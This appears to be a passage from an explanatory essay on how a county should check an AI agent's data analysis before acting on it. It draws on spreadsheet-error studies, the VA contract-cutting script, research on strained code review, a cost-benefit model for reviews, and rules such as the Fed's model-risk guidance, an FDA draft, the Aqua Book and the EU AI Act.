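If the county doesn't use an agent, its officials will probably use a spreadsheet, and people make many mistakes in spreadsheets. *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, by Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, collects audits of spreadsheets in real use. Of 113 spreadsheets audited since 1995, 88% contained errors. Panko concluded that even carefully built spreadsheets have errors in 1% or more of their formulas. At a 1% error rate, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error if the errors were independent.

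This is a good reason not to compare agents with a perfect analyst. It doesn't show that agents are better, because many spreadsheet errors are too small to change a decision, whereas the DS-STAR audit counted wrong final answers. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same data and question, and have the same experts grade their conclusions. Human analysts also disagree about defensible choices, as the soccer study found, so the county shouldn't treat one human report as the correct answer.

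Lavingia defended his script by saying that anyone could inspect it. He put the code on GitHub, a public website for sharing programs, and said he would have liked the entire federal government to use it so that the public could see how agencies chose their cuts. This openness helped, because reporters could trace errors to the 10,000-character limit and to particular phrases in the prompt, which they couldn't have done with an official who skimmed each contract and kept no notes. But the code shows only what the script sent to the model, not why the model gave a particular answer. To see which contracts it had flagged, reporters also needed a source inside the VA, as GIJN explains.

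Agencies often don't keep the records that an audit needs. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that an inspector general reviewed five uses of AI at the US tax agency and found that four had no testing documents. Managers said they had checked the data but had not made documentation a priority. The review covered AI in general, not just language models. Another inspector general found that the VA had no way to identify records that clinical staff had made with AI chat tools and later search them for errors, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*.

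An automated analysis is also inexpensive to repeat and check. The county could afford 100 runs of its agent but could hardly hire 100 statisticians. However, repeated runs may all make the same mistake, and a check helps only if somebody carries it out. A short program could have compared the VA contract values with the public database before anyone saw the list. Lavingia blamed his script's faults partly on a lack of time and proper tools.

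The VA defended its approach by citing the scale of the review. Kasperowicz said that, as far as the department knew, nobody had done such a review before, and he called it a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia thought that people couldn't read so many contracts in 30 days. If the alternative is no review at all, even a rough script can help staff decide which contracts to read first, since a wrong flag then wastes only some reading time. But a rushed reader may treat the flag as a recommendation, so an agency that uses a script only to set priorities should still require the reader to give reasons based on the full contract.

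### The case against, and some replies

A faulty script repeats its error in every case it processes, whereas a person who misreads contracts affects only the ones they handle. Lavingia's script, for example, cut off every long contract at the same point, regardless of what the rest contained.

Repetition also makes a fault easier to find and fix. If a script gets 5% of cases wrong, a reviewer who checks 59 random cases and recognises any error in them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Changing a single line may then correct every error. If 100 officials each misread contracts in their own way, no single correction would fix all their errors. Repetition is therefore most dangerous when an agency acts on all the results before anyone has checked a sample.

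The Observer piece is more concerned with fluent writing. A polished research report used to be a sign that skilled people had spent weeks on it, but a model can write up a weak study as smoothly as a strong one. In a survey the piece describes, 92% of 154 market-research professionals said that people outside their departments were producing and acting on AI research with no oversight of its methods. These respondents have an interest in the answer, since the people they complain about are bypassing them. Human consultants can also write well about a bad study. The county could reduce the problem by looking at the number of patients, the results of any checks and the exact comparison before it reads the recommendation.

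Reading all of this takes time, and models can produce work faster than people can check it. In October 2026, Google paused most new submissions to a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws in its open-source software, because most of the automated reports it received were invalid. For ordinary programming, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect.

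The company nearly reached its goal after ten months. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. Automated reviewers filled most of the gap.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
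| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. Another study, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), draws on interviews with 24 developers with heavy review loads at a multinational company, and warns that fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that many pull requests written by agents get no human review. Most of the reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported a larger volume of work.

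Quality didn't visibly suffer at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. One possible reply to the worry about review is that people had been reading more code than necessary, but the researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures miss many defects and give little indication of how easy the code will be to maintain. The reassuring result is also less relevant to the county than the worrying one, because nobody will complain that the county's estimate is two percentage points too low, as software users may when a program misbehaves.

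Even reviewers with enough time miss errors. In one of Panko's experiments, students working alone found 63% of the errors he had planted in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%. Students may do worse than professionals, but one reviewer's approval doesn't prove that an analysis is correct.

Responsibility can also become unclear when a model does the analysis, a manager writes the prompt and an executive approves the result. At the VA, Lavingia said that humans ended the contracts, while employees said they couldn't tell which humans. They could both be right. Legal rulings have still assigned responsibility. McMahon held the government responsible for its use of ChatGPT, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. Such rulings come after the harm, but the county could avoid some of the confusion by naming one official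 in advance who must approve the analysis, be able to explain it, and have the power to reject it.

### When a review pays for itself

Whether the county should pay for a review depends on how likely the analysis is to be wrong and how much a wrong decision would cost. Let $p$ be the chance of an error that changes the decision, $L$ the resulting loss, $d$ the share of such errors that the review catches in time, and $C$ its cost. The expected loss without a review is $pL$, and the net value of the review is

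$$V = d\,p\,L - C$$

If an error has a 2% chance of occurring and would cost the county $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000. A review that catches 70% of errors reduces the expected loss by $700. If the review costs $400, the county saves $300 on average.

False alarms reduce this gain. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct analyses, and each rejection causes a delay that costs $2,000, the expected cost of false alarms is 0.98 × 0.05 × $2,000, or $98, which lowers the net value to $202. A second reviewer at the same price wouldn't be worth paying for. Only $300 of expected loss remains after the first review, so catching 70% of the remaining errors would save $210, and less if both reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes.

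The county probably doesn't know $p$ very accurately, but it may not need to. Ignoring false alarms, the review pays for itself whenever $p$ is above

$$\frac{C}{dL} = \frac{400}{0.7 \times 50{,}000} \approx 1.1\%$$

The county would need about 260 clean test cases to show that its pipeline was better than this, so it should normally pay for the review at these prices. It should consider the value of $d$ just as carefully, because a reviewer who catches 70% of all errors won't save $700 if most of the errors caught are spelling mistakes in the report.

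The loss should also include harm to people who have no part in the decision. If the county counts only its own budget, it leaves out what patients suffer when they return to hospital, and it may wrongly conclude that a review isn't worthwhile.

### One error in 10,000 cases

Suppose an agency uses one script to make 10,000 decisions, each with a 2% chance of error, and each error costs $50,000. The expected loss is $10 million whether the errors are independent or all have the same cause, but the range of possible losses is very different in the two cases.

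If the errors are independent, about 200 decisions will be wrong, and the loss will almost certainly be close to $10 million. Someone has to review every decision to find the wrong ones. The reviews cost $400 each, or $4 million in total, and save $7 million.

If the decisions are all right or all wrong depending on a single fault, there is a 98% chance of no loss and a 2% chance of losing $500 million. One $400 review of the script before use, with the same 70% chance of catching the fault, saves an average of $7 million. The expected loss of $10 million is a poor guide by itself, because an agency that could absorb that amount might not survive losing $500 million.

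Such an agency should also limit the damage a missed fault can do. If it applies the script to 100 cases and waits for the results before continuing, a shared fault costs at most $5 million at that stage. This works only if the errors become visible during the wait. A wrong payment may lead to a complaint within days, but the effect of cancelling a maintenance contract may not appear until a machine breaks.

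### Decisions that are hard to undo

The $50,000 loss in the first calculation might be the cost of one year of extra readmissions after the county closes a programme that works. If officials notice the mistake and reopen the programme within a year, the loss goes no higher. But if the nurses have taken other jobs and the county needs ten years to rebuild the service, the loss is about $500,000.

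| Situation | Expected loss | Net value of the $400 review |
|---|---|---|
| County can reopen the programme after a year | $1,000 | $300 |
| Same, but the chance of error is only 0.5% | $250 | −$225 |
| Rebuilding takes ten years | $10,000 | $6,600 |
| One shared fault affects 10,000 decisions | $10 million | About $7 million |

A longer-lasting loss can also justify a better review. Suppose a statistician charges $2,000 to rebuild the analysis and catches 95% of errors. If the county can reverse its decision after a year, this review saves $950, less than its price. If reversing the decision takes ten years, the review saves $9,500, for a net value of $7,500, compared with $6,600 for the cheaper review.

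The NEH grants show how quickly a decision can become irreversible. The philosopher Katalin Balog had a fellowship to write a book in 2025, and says it required her to take leave from her teaching job. The government ended the fellowship in April 2025, and McMahon's ruling came in May 2026, more than four months after the fellowship would have finished. Even if she eventually receives the money, the year she had set aside for the book has passed.

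Wrongly closing the programme would be harder for the county to undo than wrongly keeping it. Keeping it would waste some money, but the county could still close it next year, whereas closing it now may mean losing the nurses for good. A recommendation to close therefore deserves a stricter review than one to continue, even if the agent is equally confident in both. The county should also keep measuring readmissions after either decision, so that it can discover a mistake and try to reverse it.

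### What existing rules ask for

Organisations have used statistical models for important decisions for decades, and regulators have written rules for them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), which replaced US bank regulators' main guidance from 2011, advises banks to validate a model before they first use it, compare its results with what later happens, and examine risks that several models share, such as a common data source. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough authority to get it changed.

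The guidance is not binding and is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as new and rapidly changing, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for them. But if an agent writes an ordinary regression that a bank then uses to estimate losses, the regression appears to fit the guidance's definition of a model, even though the agent is excluded.

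The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed AI more directly in January 2025, in a draft called *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. FDA guidance consists of recommendations, not binding rules. The draft sets out seven steps for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality:

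1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible enough for that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the draft's examples, a model decides which trial participants can safely go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The risk is high because the decision uses no other evidence and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks how full vials of an injectable drug are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of the vials, so the decision relies less on the model. The comparison with hospital admission codes suggested earlier would likewise reduce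 the county's reliance on the agent.

The UK government's Aqua Book, which covers analysis of every kind, sets out separate roles for the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and the person who assures its quality. The Treasury first published it in 2015, after mistakes by human modellers had led the government to cancel its award of the West Coast rail franchise in 2012. It also calls for more checking when an analysis is complex or the decision is important, and for a clear account of the uncertainty. These principles apply regardless of who or what wrote the code. An agent could do much of the analyst's work, but a second agent's approval would not relieve the officials of their responsibilities.

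The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four that imposes legal duties specifically for AI. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documents and logs, and achieve suitable accuracy. Providers must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An amending law postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

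The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether individuals qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care. A European county that used an agent to choose which patients got a nurse would probably have to comply. A county that used the same agent to decide whether to end the whole programme might not have to, because the agent would be evaluating the service rather than any person's right to it, even though ending the programme would mean every patient lost their visits.
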